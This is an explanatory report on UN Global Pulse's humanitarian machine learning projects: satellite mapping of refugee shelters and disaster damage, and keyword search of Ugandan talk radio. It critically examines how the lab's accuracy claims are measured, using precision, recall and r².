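# UN Global Pulse's machine learning projects for humanitarian and development work

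## What Global Pulse is and how its AI projects are judged

UN Global Pulse started in 2009 and has been the United Nations Secretary-General's Innovation Lab since 2022. Its staff build and test tools that use data and artificial intelligence (AI), usually with other UN bodies, governments, universities and companies, and they coach UN teams that want to do the same. It has offices in New York, Finland, Indonesia and Uganda. It works partly through two larger UN bodies, the project services office UNOPS and the UN Development Programme, and under their rules.

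The lab's machine learning projects cover three tasks. Image models mark shelters, floodwater and damaged buildings in satellite pictures. Speech recognition software turns Ugandan talk radio into text that analysts can search by topic. Other software searches social media posts for hate speech and false information. The lab was working with all three media by 2018, when the director of UN Global Pulse showed slides of a model counting structures in a refugee camp in Nigeria, software transcribing rural radio programmes, and a tool that detected anti-refugee tweets along possible routes through Europe.

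### From an alert system to a network of labs

The idea for Global Pulse came out of the financial crisis of 2008–9. Governments asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon how the crisis was affecting their populations, but the UN could tell them little because the household surveys it had were three to five years old, according to UN News' *The UN body with its finger on the pulse of sustainable development* (2015). In 2011, Ban told the General Assembly that too often, by the time hard evidence arrives from households, "the harm has already been done" (UN News, *Ban urges greater use of data and new technologies*, 2011). Companies were already analysing phone and internet data to understand their customers, and Ban wanted the UN to do the same for people who were losing jobs or struggling to eat.

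United Nations planners first had in mind a Global Impact and Vulnerability Alert System (GIVAS), a single open data platform that would combine yearly statistics with real-time data. In iRevolutions' *Global Impact and Vulnerability Alert System (GIVAS)* (2009), a blogger commended the new data collection but feared another early warning system whose alerts would never connect to a response. That concern remains, although the name is no longer used. A map or an alert is useful only if someone acts differently because of it, and showing this is much harder than showing that the map is correct.

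Under its new name, the project became a set of labs rather than a single platform. Indonesia and Uganda were setting up the first two country offices, called Pulse Labs, in 2011, and by 2015 there were labs in Jakarta, Kampala and New York. In one early project, the World Food Programme (WFP) wanted to know about poverty in a central African country between its surveys, which it ran every two to four years. Global Pulse obtained tens of millions of anonymous phone records and compared airtime spending with 7,000 WFP household surveys. Airtime spending predicted poverty well, so it could be used when there was no recent survey. The method still needed the surveys to show what a drop in airtime purchases meant.

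The mandate has since widened well beyond data. *Scaling What Matters* (2026), the latest annual report, counts 23 projects for 2025. Only three belong to UN Global Pulse's main AI programme, DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action), a partnership that builds AI products for aid agencies. In other projects, staff were helping Indonesia draft a policy on sea level rise and helping two Ugandan cities plan their statistics. They also ran an Accelerator Programme for other UN teams' inventions, which took in 22 teams over 2024 and 2025 and gave eight of them a total of $480,000.

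### Funding and UN reform

Donors have been able to pay into a common trust fund for Global Pulse since May 2023. The table shows their deposits in millions of US dollars, from the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025 and 2026).

| Donor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | – | 4.77 | – |
| UN Foundation/UN Partnership Office | – | – | 2.76 |
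| Australia | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| United Nations | – | 0.22 | – |
| Total | 0.64 | 5.49 | 3.25 |

Income fell by about 41% from 2024 to 2025, though a single Finnish deposit made up most of the 2024 figure and may have been meant to last several years. In the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Global Pulse* (2026), Global Pulse's portfolio manager, Talea von Lupin, defended the pooled arrangement by comparing it to venture capital. She argued that donors share the risk that a project fails, a few successes justify the rest, and another donor can step in when one steps back. The table fits that description, but it also shows that few donors are available to step in.

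Spending, by contrast, rose to $4.55 million in 2025, from $1.87 million in the whole period before, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026). About $2.9 million remained at the end of the year, enough for seven or eight months at the 2025 rate. Roughly $2.1 million of that was for DISHA, which also received all the money the fund passed on to projects in 2025. The accounts exclude any money donors have promised for later years, and the consultancy McKinsey gives DISHA free staff time, so the balance alone doesn't show how long the work can continue. Still, about 86% of programme costs go to staff and Global Pulse has few purchases to postpone, so it would probably have to cut jobs if a large donor left.

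The rest of the UN is short of money too. Devex reported in *The UN budget was shrinking well before Trump* that the UN's income had been falling for two years before the United States cut its funding in 2025. In March 2025 the Secretary-General launched UN80, a reform meant to make the UN system more effective and coherent. By mid-2026 it had entered a phase that UN News called decisive in *UN80 initiative* (2026). Much of the outcome is still open. The Secretary-General's progress report of May 2026, the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2026), left the shape of the next phase to the member states.

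The effect of this on Global Pulse itself is hard to see from outside. UN Global Pulse's *Innovating for a Future-Ready United Nations* (2025), the annual report for 2024, lists bases in Jakarta, Kampala, Helsinki and New York, and its teams still worked from the same four regions in 2025. The number of projects rose from 15 to 23, while the number of partners fell from 79 to 49. Global Pulse presents UN80 mainly as an opportunity. Its staff helped design a technology accelerator for the reform and are advising on a data commons for the whole UN system.

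### What aid agencies are short of

After a disaster, agencies need to know how many people it affected, where they are sheltering and which buildings and roads it damaged. UN Global Pulse argues in *What is DISHA?* that one shared tool can serve every agency because they all need the same information. Household surveys take too long to help in the first week. Satellites can photograph a damaged town quickly, but someone must then examine the images building by building, which often takes 10 to 14 days for a large disaster, and there are too few analysts to meet the demand. Maps of refugee settlements also go out of date because shelters come and go faster than anyone redraws the maps, and no one has mapped the settlements comprehensively worldwide for several years.

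Many of the worst-affected people cannot report their needs online. According to the United Nations' *Big Data for Sustainable Development* page, the digital divide is still widening, especially in Africa, the least developed countries and small island states. A tool that analyses only social media therefore tends to miss people without an internet connection, which is the main reason for analysing rural radio instead. Satellite images do not depend on anyone being connected, but they show roofs and water and cannot show what people think or lack.

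### From prototype to operational use

Usually, a UN agency or government tells the nearest Pulse Lab what problem it has and what information would help. The lab finds companies and universities with the data or skills, and together they develop a method. If the method works, the lab turns it into an application that the agency's staff can use daily or weekly.

Three stages in this sequence are easy to confuse because their demonstrations can look much the same. A prototype is software that works on data its builders chose. In a pilot, the intended users try the software on real cases, normally with the builders available to help and the old method still in use. A tool is in operational use when staff run it as part of their ordinary work and its results reach decision-makers.

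Most problems found in pilots have little to do with the software's quality. In Uganda, Global Pulse and its partners tried a digital tracker of visitor numbers at nine tourist sites. Connections dropped, sites kept inconsistent records, and operators did not want to share figures they considered commercial secrets. The team gave up on live data entry and had the software read scans of the paper registers the sites already kept.

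The last step can depend more on contracts than on software. One DISHA tool uses anonymised phone data to estimate where people in the Philippines have gone after a disaster. After earlier pilots, it became a continuous service in 2025, once the phone company Globe Telecom had agreed to supply daily data on more than 50 million subscribers. A standard user agreement then let aid agencies join without negotiating their own terms. From June 2025, the tool ran in at least six disasters.

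Global Pulse has given two dates for when DISHA's building damage tool became operational. In its report for 2024, it described the tool as "fully operational" by December, after tests on nine disasters. A year later, it dated the move from pilot to operational use to 2025, when UNOSAT, the UN Satellite Centre, began to run the tool repeatedly in live emergencies. The later date is more meaningful because the tool was available before then but not in regular use. DISHA's shelter mapping had not reached routine use by the end of 2025.

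UN Global Pulse's *Scaling the Summit* (2023) examined why many UN projects fail to scale. It found that local pilots were hard to extend to other countries, teams lacked expertise, and UN funding rules left little room for trial and error. Global Pulse responded with the Accelerator Programme.

### How a model learns a task

Most models in these projects learn from labelled examples. For shelter mapping, an example is a section of a satellite image on which an analyst has outlined every shelter. The model is a neural network, which is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in the image and guesses where the shelters are. The training program compares the guess with the analyst's outlines, adjusts the values to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this over many examples. Developers then test the model on labelled images kept out of training, because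 a model can do well on the images it was trained on but badly on new ones.

The main difficulty is using a model in a new place. A base model is one that developers trained on other places and apply unchanged to a new one. If it was trained on white tents on bare sand, it may do poorly on mud-walled huts under trees. Adaptation, also called fine-tuning, means training the base model further on a few examples from the new place that analysts have labelled. This takes far fewer labels than training a model from scratch. But labelling uses analysts' scarce time, so in an emergency adaptation helps only if an hour of labelling saves more than an hour of mapping by hand.

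PulseSatellite, a web tool that Global Pulse built with UNOSAT, lets analysts retrain a model in this way as they work. UN Global Pulse wrote in *Inputs to UN-Space publication 2022* (2022) that the two organisations were also preparing test sets for shelters, building outlines and damage. More and more models were coming from outside the UN, and their developers had often trained them on regions where the UN does not work. A high score in those regions is weak evidence that a model will work well elsewhere, such as in a camp in the Sahel.

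### Precision, recall and the price of a mistake

Suppose a settlement has 100 shelters, and a model marks 90 places as shelters, 80 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of the model's marks that are correct, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. *Recall* is the share of the real shelters that the model finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%.

The total, 90, is only 10% below the truth even though the model made 30 mistakes, because the false marks cancel out half of the misses. A nearly correct total is therefore little evidence that the map is right. It may be good enough for an agency that wants a rough population figure, but not for one that wants to bring a tarpaulin to each family.

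A model usually gives each possible shelter a score, and its users partly control the balance between the two errors by deciding how high the score must be to count. With a lower cutoff, the same model might make 120 marks, of which 92 are right. Recall would rise to 92% and precision would drop to 77%. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1, summarizes how precise a model stays across all levels of recall. It is useful for comparing models but doesn't show an agency where to set the cutoff.

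How to judge a project's mistakes depends on the harm each kind can do. If a model misses a shelter, staff may leave out a household when they plan food or vaccines. If it marks a shelter that isn't there, a team may go to an empty field. Andreas Kortis, who leads product work at DISHA, told AFP that the aim is to inform agencies early enough that they do not end up in "the wrong place" while people elsewhere need them (Geo News, *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid*, 2026). Where an analyst checks the output, false marks are usually easier to correct, because deleting one takes a moment while finding a missed shelter means searching the whole image again. But when a system monitors people's speech, a false mark may put an innocent person under suspicion, and the harms listed in the 2018 slides included surveillance and persecution.

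Published results often use other measures, and some of these are much weaker evidence. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is misleading when the thing sought is rare. If 50 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, a model that marks every building as intact is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. A figure for time saved does not show how many errors the faster method made. UN Global Pulse reports that 5.6 million people were affected in the disasters where the Philippine phone data tool ran. That figure measures the size of the disasters, not how many people got help sooner or got help they would otherwise have missed, which precision and recall cannot measure either.

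## Finding shelters, floods and damaged buildings in satellite images

UN Global Pulse's two main tools for satellite images are PulseSatellite, which maps shelters in refugee settlements, and DISHA, which maps damaged buildings. Both adapt to a new place in much the same way. A base model draws a first map, an analyst labels or corrects part of it, and those labels are used to adapt the model.

### Counting shelters

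A single settlement can have tens of thousands of shelters, which take an experienced UNOSAT analyst some days to mark and a second analyst then checks. Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues (2018), in *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data*, tested whether a neural network could do part of this work. They used 13 sets of images from South Sudan, Nigeria and Iraq, two of which showed the same settlement, Doro, in 2014 and 2017. UNOSAT's analysts had already marked the shelters with points, and annotators then traced 87,137 outlines. The team cut the images into tiles of 300 by 300 pixels, about 150 metres across. They also rotated and flipped the tiles and varied their brightness and scale, because tiles from one settlement look alike and a model can easily learn to recognise a few camps rather than shelters in general.

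Their model, Mask R-CNN, is a neural network that identifies individual objects. Its first layers, already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, turn a tile into a set of visual features. Later layers place boxes of many sizes and shapes over the tile, adjust the ones that seem to contain a shelter, and mark the shelter's pixels inside each box. Analysts can use the marked pixels to measure roof area as well as count roofs.

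In a satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels, a shelter 3 metres wide is only 6 pixels across, or about 36 pixels in all, and a hut made of local branches can look like a bush or a rock. Analysts handle this by reasoning about the surroundings. For example, a shadow inside the walls suggests that a structure has no roof. That kind of reasoning is hard to build into a detection model.

For each settlement, Quinn and colleagues trained a base model on the other settlements and ran it on the one left out. They then adapted the model with labels from 10% to 50% of that settlement and tested it on the rest. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was more than a quarter of the total area the two covered. Under this lenient rule, a box of the right size could sit almost 1.8 metres to one side of a 3-metre shelter and still pass, which is fine for counting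 shelters but too loose for measuring roofs.

Mean average precision was 0.75 for the base models and 0.78 after adaptation on half of each settlement. This is a small gain for labelling half a camp, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because the adapted models were tested only on the other half. Results varied widely across the 13 image sets: nine improved, one stayed the same and three got worse. The table gives average precision for six of these sets, with densities calculated from the study's counts and areas.

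| Settlement | Shelters per km² | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wau, South Sudan | 39,800 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Ngala, Nigeria | 3,500 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Yida, South Sudan | 600 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Juba, South Sudan | 13,900 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Khaldiyah, Iraq | 2,600 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| K-18, Iraq | 2,500 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Quinn and colleagues write that Juba and Wau had by far the lowest scores, which they attribute to density because the model has trouble separating shelters that touch. But the labels on their chart show Juba's base model scoring exactly the average, and Ngala scoring below Juba both before and after adaptation, so either the labels or the text must be wrong. If the labels are right, density explains the low score in Wau well, where each shelter has only about 25 square metres including the paths, but it can't explain the one in Ngala, which is a quarter as dense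 as Juba. Colour seems to matter little, as the two settlements with the best scores after adaptation had only greyscale images.

Quinn and colleagues report that false detections take an analyst longer to fix than missed shelters, because the analyst must first work out which marks are false and then clean them up in mapping software. Deleting a long run of mistakes also feels like going backwards. These are reasons to use a high cutoff for a map that an analyst will finish by hand, so that it has fewer marks but a larger share of them are correct. If the first map has too many errors of either kind, the analyst would do better to start from a blank image.

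Adaptation took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and detection took about 18 seconds per square kilometre, so computing time was not the obstacle. Quinn and colleagues suggested judging analysts and the model as a team, but they did not time analysts working with and without the model. Without such a test, a score of 0.78 does not show whether the model saves any work.

### PulseSatellite's later test and its flood model

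PulseSatellite made this method available through a web page. An analyst picks a starting model, such as a general shelter model or one already adapted to desert, corrects its output on some of the tiles and retrains it. *PulseSatellite* (Logar, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) reports that in independent tests adaptation raised "camp completion rates" from 77.3% to 94.7%, with a final "user accuracy" of 94.4%. The paper doesn't define either term or give the number of camps or the amount of labelling. In satellite mapping, user accuracy normally means precision, and completion is most likely recall.

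On that reading, in a camp of 10,000 shelters the adapted model would find 9,470 and miss 530. It would also make about 560 false marks, bringing its count to about 10,030. That count is only about 0.3% too high, but the map would contain nearly 1,100 errors, so a team delivering something to each shelter would still need an analyst to check it. Even so, the result is much more encouraging than the one from 2018, because before adaptation the model would have missed 2,270 shelters.

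The flood model classifies pixels as water or land without separating objects. Analysts usually map floods by setting brightness thresholds and cleaning up the result, which takes several hours. PulseSatellite's network, a U-Net, takes minutes. Logar and colleagues trained and tested it on images from Bangladesh and Somalia and report overall accuracy above 90%, about the same as the manual method. But where water covers only a small part of an image, precision and recall for the flooded pixels would be more informative than overall accuracy.

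Global Pulse's shelter work has since moved to a different model. According to DISHA, its settlement mapping product uses Open Buildings, a Google model that outlines buildings in satellite images. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was still testing it in July 2026. Joint Data Center's *Automate and scale shelter detection using artificial intelligence and high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes UNHCR's plan to run the model on settlements in varied terrain, check a sample against manual labels, and assess whether the method is cheaper and easier to sustain than manual mapping. UNHCR and its partners manage nearly 1,000 settlements, so even a modest saving for each would add up.

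### How DISHA maps damaged buildings

Judging damage is harder than finding shelters, since the model must assess a building's condition as well as its location. Bromley, Jauer and Matias, who work for UNOSAT, the UN Secretary-General's office and Google, describe the steps:

1. UNOSAT obtains high-resolution images from before and after the disaster, which can take from less than a day to several days.
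2. Open Buildings outlines the buildings, or analysts take the outlines from a public source such as OpenStreetMap.
3. A model called SKAI Zero-Shot uses the later image alone to make a first map of where damage looks worst. It needs no examples from the new disaster.
4. Analysts compare the two images for a sample of buildings, chosen to cover different levels of likely damage, and label each one.
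5. These labels adapt a second version of SKAI, which then classifies all the remaining buildings.
6. An analyst reviews the map, corrects it where necessary and sends it to aid agencies.

UN Global Pulse has since put the whole sequence into one graphical interface, so that analysts without data science training can run it. Labelling and adaptation are now optional, and an analyst in a hurry can work from the first map alone, though this is riskier. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a comparable Microsoft tool, cites a study of 13 disasters in which models trained on past events lost accuracy on new ones. Microsoft's tool therefore trains a small new model for each disaster.

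### The test on nine past disasters

UNOSAT compared AI-assisted maps with its own manual ones for nine disasters between 2021 and 2024, including earthquakes, floods, storms, a fire and a volcanic eruption. Bromley and colleagues report that, with AI, analysts could on average cover seven times the area and produce first findings six times faster, in under a day. They call these findings "directional", meaning that they show roughly where the damage is. The work is therefore faster partly because the product is rougher than a finished manual map.

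The accuracy figure is weaker. SKAI reached 0.75 or more when analysts gave it a large sample with a good balance of damaged and undamaged buildings. Bromley and colleagues do not say what mix of buildings they scored it on, and the mix matters a great deal. Suppose the model is right about 75% of buildings of either kind, and a storm has damaged 500 out of 10,000. It would find 375 of the damaged buildings and wrongly mark 2,375 intact ones, so only 14% of its marks would be correct.

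The most effective models also needed at least 500 examples of each class. Some of the areas that UNOSAT maps don't have 500 damaged buildings, and if a flood damages 600, analysts who label 500 of them have nearly finished the job by hand. The tool therefore suits large disasters much better than small ones like those Global Pulse has tried to detect from Ugandan radio. The threshold may be due more to SKAI than to the task. Robinson and colleagues tested a simple classifier on labelled images of past disasters. With a few dozen examples per disaster, it scored a damaged building above an intact one about 84% of the time. They warn that most images in a real response line up less well with the building outlines.

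### Hurricane Melissa and the meaning of r²

UNOSAT began using the tool in live emergencies in late 2025, and UN Global Pulse counts 11 activations in nine countries. The largest response it describes followed Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The team processed 3,776 square kilometres and gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings, far more than analysts could have checked individually in that time. Comparisons with manual assessments, including one by UNOSAT for Saint Elizabeth Parish, gave r² scores between 0.84 and 0.94. UN Global Pulse considers scores above 0.8 good enough for operational use.

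UN Global Pulse describes r² as a measure of similarity that is 1 when two maps are identical, and explains that it comes from correlating the two. If it is the usual squared correlation, the formula is

$$r^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the analysts' damage figure for area $i$, $y_i$ is the model's, and the barred letters are averages. Identical maps do score 1, but so do many others. Say analysts count 10, 20 and 40 damaged buildings in three districts and the model counts 20, 40 and 80. Doubling every $y_i$ multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by four, so r² is still exactly 1, although the model reports 140 damaged buildings instead of 70.

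The score also compares the maps area by area, so a missed building and a false mark in the same area cancel out. If the comparison used damage counts, both maps would show more damage in towns than in farmland because towns have more buildings, even if the model were poor at telling damaged houses from intact ones nearby. UN Global Pulse does not give the size of the areas, and larger areas usually give a higher score.

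A high r² is still good evidence that a model can help decide where to send teams first, because that decision depends mostly on which areas are worse than others. It is much weaker evidence that the model can be used to estimate quantities. The UN Development Programme used the damage maps to estimate that the hurricane had left about 4.8 million tonnes of debris, including 2.1 million from buildings. It called these minimum estimates, based on damage data from UNOSAT and Copernicus, the EU's satellite programme. A model that doubled every damage count could roughly double the estimate of building debris without changing r².

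Users would have learned more from precision and recall, which can be measured during a response. For the same hurricane, Robinson and colleagues had people label a sample of buildings by eye, and estimated 96% recall and 82% precision around Black River, and 86% recall and 71% precision around Montego Bay. They used the results to estimate a range of 26,000 to 37,000 damaged buildings for Black River. DISHA's software already draws samples for validation, so DISHA could publish precision and recall too.

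### Checks on the ground

All of these comparisons for Jamaica treat someone's reading of an image as the truth. If a roof is intact but the rooms below are ruined, the analyst and the model will both label the house undamaged, and the comparison will count the model as correct. UNOSAT's map *Building Damage Assessment in Black River Village, Saint Elizabeth Parish* shows 314 destroyed and 1,183 damaged buildings identified by analysts, and states that no one has yet validated the result in the field.

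UN Global Pulse's account of the Jamaica deployment compares the AI map only with other maps, but ground data exist. *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 86,616 households by the Ministry of Labour and Social Security. In Saint Elizabeth, where UNOSAT's comparison gave an r² of 0.91, the ministry classed 7,181 homes as having major damage and 2,394 as destroyed. These totals can't be compared directly with the AI map because the survey covered only about 16,000 of the parish's 54,000 dwellings and left out shops and sheds. But someone with the addresses could look up each surveyed home on the map and calculate the map's precision and recall.

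The closest thing to an independent ground test comes from an earlier disaster, the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) checked SKAI (the Google and World Food Programme model) and a Microsoft model on 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. SKAI found three of the seven damaged facilities, a recall of 43%, and wrongly marked one of the 31 others as damaged. With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from 10% to 82%. Only the dialysis centres had damage reports from the ground, and SKAI found one of the four that were damaged. For the hospitals, people again judged the damage from satellite images.

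Ramachandran and colleagues found 11 facilities whose damage at least one of the models had misjudged, and six of these had collapsed completely. Rubble may not look like a damaged building. When they instead flagged every facility in a heavily damaged neighbourhood, SKAI's recall rose to 57%, but its false alarms rose from one to five. DISHA now has newer Google models, so these numbers do not measure today's tool, but they are a good reason not to use such a map to decide whether a particular hospital is standing. It is feasible to check damage maps against data collected on the ground. Robinson and colleagues report that after a 2023 tornado in Mississippi, an earlier version of Microsoft's method reached 86% precision and 80% recall against field data.

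### Cloud, donated models and sensitive images

Storms bring cloud, which can make satellite images useless just when agencies most need them. After Melissa, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in the images that Microsoft used for Black River. Bromley and colleagues acknowledge the problem but offer no remedy beyond waiting for usable images. Robinson and colleagues marked the hidden buildings as unknown. This label matters because a reader who mistakes a blank area for an undamaged one may send help elsewhere. Robinson's team also used photographs from aircraft for two parishes, and in other disasters they have used radar, which works through cloud.

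DISHA also depends on Google. UN Global Pulse says that Google Research gave it free access to Google's latest models for outlining buildings and assessing damage, and the shelter product now relies on the company's work too. Some of the expertise has also moved there, since John Quinn, who led the 2018 shelter study at Global Pulse, later worked on Open Buildings at Google. If Google withdrew its newer models, DISHA could probably continue with the original SKAI, which is open source, and building outlines from OpenStreetMap, but with older software and more labelling by hand. The arrangement seems reasonable for a lab with little money, provided that someone maintains the fallback.

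A map of shelters can also help people who want to harm those living in them. Satellite images are generally too coarse to show individuals, but they show where a displaced group lives and whether its camp is growing. Quinn and colleagues called for agreed ethical rules before anyone experiments with such data. For damage maps, the partners have responded to the risk by controlling access. At first only UNOSAT's analysts could use the tool, but UN Global Pulse now invites other UN humanitarian teams to apply. UNOSAT shares its maps of sensitive areas only with selected humanitarian staff. UNHCR, however, plans to publish the centre points of the shelters it maps, free for public use. The Joint Data Center's description of that plan mentions quality checks, but no exception for settlements where publishing the locations could endanger people.

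## Searching radio talk in Uganda

Few people in rural Uganda use social media, so Pulse Lab Kampala turned to radio. In the 2014 census, 55% of households named radio as their main source of information, 20% named word of mouth and only 7% the internet. Listeners also share their own views on air, because phone-in shows are popular and nearly everyone has a mobile phone. *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017) describes the Radio Content Analysis Tool, which the lab built with Stellenbosch University in South Africa to find radio talk that matters to aid agencies and the government.

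Ugandan stations broadcast an estimated 7.5 million spoken words a day, about 80 times as many as the daily national newspapers print. The estimate is rough, as it assumes that 216 stations are on air for 18 hours a day with talk a quarter of the time, but even a tenth of that many words would be too much for a small team to listen to. Other organisations put questions to radio audiences and collected the replies by text message. The lab preferred to search talk already on air, because people's answers depend on how someone asks the question, and collecting them requires a separate set-up for each participating station.

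### From broadcast to database

The lab installed radio receivers in Kampala and Gulu. They were made from small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers and an FM antenna. Kampala, the capital, has 59 stations, and its main language is Luganda. Gulu, the largest town in the north, where the main language is Acholi, has only 15 stations, but the region was poor, recovering from conflict and taking in many refugees.

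Software first removed music and other non-speech sounds, then converted the speech to text using a dictionary of how each word sounds, a model of the sounds in the recording, and a model of which words tend to follow each other. The team had very little data to build these from. KPBS's *Turn On, Tune In, Transcribe*, an NPR report from 2016, put the transcribed speech at 10 hours per language, while large companies had tens of thousands of hours for English. For Acholi, the main written source was a translation of the Bible, whose language is not much like the speech on a phone-in show. The first version recognised about 20% of words correctly. By 2017, the software had a vocabulary of 34,415 Luganda and 14,381 Acholi words, and it recognised about 50% of words correctly in Luganda and 60% in Acholi.

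A keyword filter then searched the text for each topic. The health filter selected a broadcast if it contained *omusawo* (doctor) or *eddagala* (medicine). *Obulamu* (health or life) was too general to select a broadcast by itself, but it counted as extra evidence. The filter rejected any discussion containing *okulya obulamu* (literally "eating life", meaning to enjoy oneself). This removed a lot of idle chat, but it would also have removed a caller's complaint about a clinic if the caller used the phrase.

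Every day the software ranked the matches by their number of keywords, and analysts listened to extracts from the original recordings. They discarded matches where the software had misidentified a word or where the word was used in discussing an irrelevant topic, as in "a flood of accusations". They translated the relevant clips literally into English to keep their own interpretations out, labelled them by topic and type of speaker, and added them to a searchable database.

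### How a poor transcript can still reveal a topic

People discussing a flood usually mention it more than once. If the software catches each mention half the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of $n$ mentions is

$$1-(1-0.5)^n$$

For four mentions this is 1 − 0.0625, or about 94%.

In practice the mistakes are not independent. A caller on a bad line is hard to recognise throughout the call, and the software cannot find a word that is missing from its vocabulary, however often people say it. The true figure for four mentions is therefore probably lower. But according to *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages* (2021), the system searched lattices, which are networks of alternative guesses at what someone said, so it could find a keyword even when its best guess was a different word.

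Searching this way produces many false matches. If the software wrongly detected a keyword once in every 10,000 words, it would produce about 260 false matches a day across the 74 stations in Kampala and Gulu. This estimate relies on the lab's assumptions about how much speech the stations broadcast.

By September 2017, analysts had reviewed 80,166 matches, and about 96% of them were irrelevant. Adverts made up 23% of the total. The team fully transcribed, translated and categorised 873 of the relevant matches, so analysts reviewed about 92 matches for every clip they used as evidence. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis give no figure for recall, the share of relevant discussions that the filters caught. Measuring it would have required listening to a sample of whole broadcasts and counting the relevant discussions that the filters missed.

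Even at 4% precision, checking the matches takes far less work than listening to everything. At half a minute each, all 80,166 matches would have taken about 670 hours to check, and the stations in the two cities broadcast about that much talk in two days. The lab could probably have filtered out many of the adverts too, since stations repeat the same recordings and it already had software that could recognise a repeated song.

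### The five pilots

Between July 2016 and early 2017, the lab tried the tool on five topics, with partners including the UN Development Programme, Uganda's health ministry and Save the Children.

Fighting in South Sudan in July 2016 drove thousands of people into Uganda, where the UN wanted to know how host communities felt about them. Analysts sorted the radio clips by hand because people raised so many different concerns. They found high acceptance at first, along with worries about disease, pregnancies, farmland and the loss of forests to firewood. UN Global Pulse's *Using machine learning to analyse radio content in Uganda*, a web page on the pilots, describes this material as anecdotal and not representative. It can show agencies which worries people have, but not how common they are.

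The best-known result came from the same pilot. In August 2016, people on the radio discussed rumours of cholera in northern refugee settlements two days before the government announced an outbreak. Two days' warning is useful against cholera, but one correct rumour is little evidence that such warnings are reliable. If the filters had picked up 20 outbreak rumours over those months and only this one had proved true, an agency acting on all of them would have sent out 19 teams unnecessarily. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis do not count the false rumours or report that anyone received a warning during those two days. Health officials may well have known about the outbreak before the announcement.

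The lab wanted to use radio reports of small disasters to fill gaps in a government database of losses, which often misses local hailstorms and lightning strikes. Northern stations supplied many detailed reports. One described a hailstorm that destroyed 13 buildings and about 100 acres of crops, and named the damaged schools and health centres. Reports from the central region were much less useful, as only 36% gave a location and only 18% mentioned the size of the losses. UN Global Pulse says on its web page that the pilot "proves" that such reports contain the location, type and extent of the damage, but this is true only of the best reports.

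People in both regions talked a lot about health services on the radio. Callers complained about poor facilities, missing medicine, and doctors who took government stock to their private clinics. One said a doctor had refused to treat someone because of how the person had voted. The health ministry could use such complaints to decide where to look for problems, but the pilot did not check whether the complaints were true.

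The malaria pilot failed because people rarely said "malaria" on air, and the usual Luganda word, *omusujja*, means fever. The filter would therefore either miss most discussions of malaria or collect talk about every illness that causes fever. Malaria caused over 27% of deaths in Uganda at the time, so a lack of mentions on the radio does not mean that a problem is small.

Detecting a campaign song was easier because the recording is always the same. Save the Children wanted to know how often stations played a song from its campaign for children's health care and education. The software found 21 of 30 plays on Mega FM in Gulu and two of four on Capital FM in Kampala, an overall recall of 68%, with no false alarms. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis suggest that weak reception may explain the misses, since a single antenna had to pick up several stations. A charity could use the tool to confirm that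 a station had played the song, but would underestimate the number of plays by about a third.

### Who speaks on air

Men phone in to talk shows much more often than women, and middle-aged and older people more often than the young. The cost of calling keeps out some of the poorest people, unless the station rings back. Survey researchers can often correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but radio analysts usually can't because callers rarely reveal their income or background.

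What people say also depends on the station. A commercial station in Kampala and a rural church station have different audiences, and presenters choose the subject and frame the discussion. Governments, charities and aid donors sponsor some shows. Callers may exaggerate or lie for political reasons, and many avoid subjects that carry stigma or could bring reprisals. Jeff Wokulira Ssebaggala, who heads a Ugandan internet freedom group, told NPR that stations censored themselves for fear of the government. An aid agency could therefore hear many complaints about clinics and few about soldiers, even where soldiers were the bigger problem.

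The software also introduces bias because it works best on newsreaders, who speak clearly in a studio, and worst on callers, who speak fast over a phone line. It is therefore most likely to miss callers, the people the lab most wanted to include. Using more stations evens out the habits of individual presenters but does not reduce this bias.

### Rumours, social tension and COVID-19

In 2018, UN Global Pulse reported on a test of whether radio could give early warning of conflict. The team mapped the programmes of 92 stations, about a third of Uganda's total, and ranked them by how much the public took part. It then concentrated on discussions and phone-ins, leaving out news, sport, celebrity gossip and music. This was a sensible way to reduce irrelevant matches, but it also excluded the newsreaders whose speech the software recognised best.

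Analysts looked for rumours, social tensions and personal accounts that might cause alarm. They found speakers who blamed refugees for an anthrax outbreak, for guns and for a rise in murders. Others alleged that officials were registering refugees more than once, or that a doctor had demanded money to look for a refugee's missing baby. UN Global Pulse quotes these examples but reports no precision or recall figures, and no case in which an agency acted on one of them. The categories also don't separate true claims from false ones. An account of double registration may cause alarm because it is true, and an agency that treated it as a rumour would make matters worse.

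Translation caused some errors. The Acholi phrase for "refugee" literally means "runners of problems", so a search for refugees also returned discussions about athletes. Analysts had to remove these discussions by hand in QataLog, the lab's tool for sorting radio and social media content.

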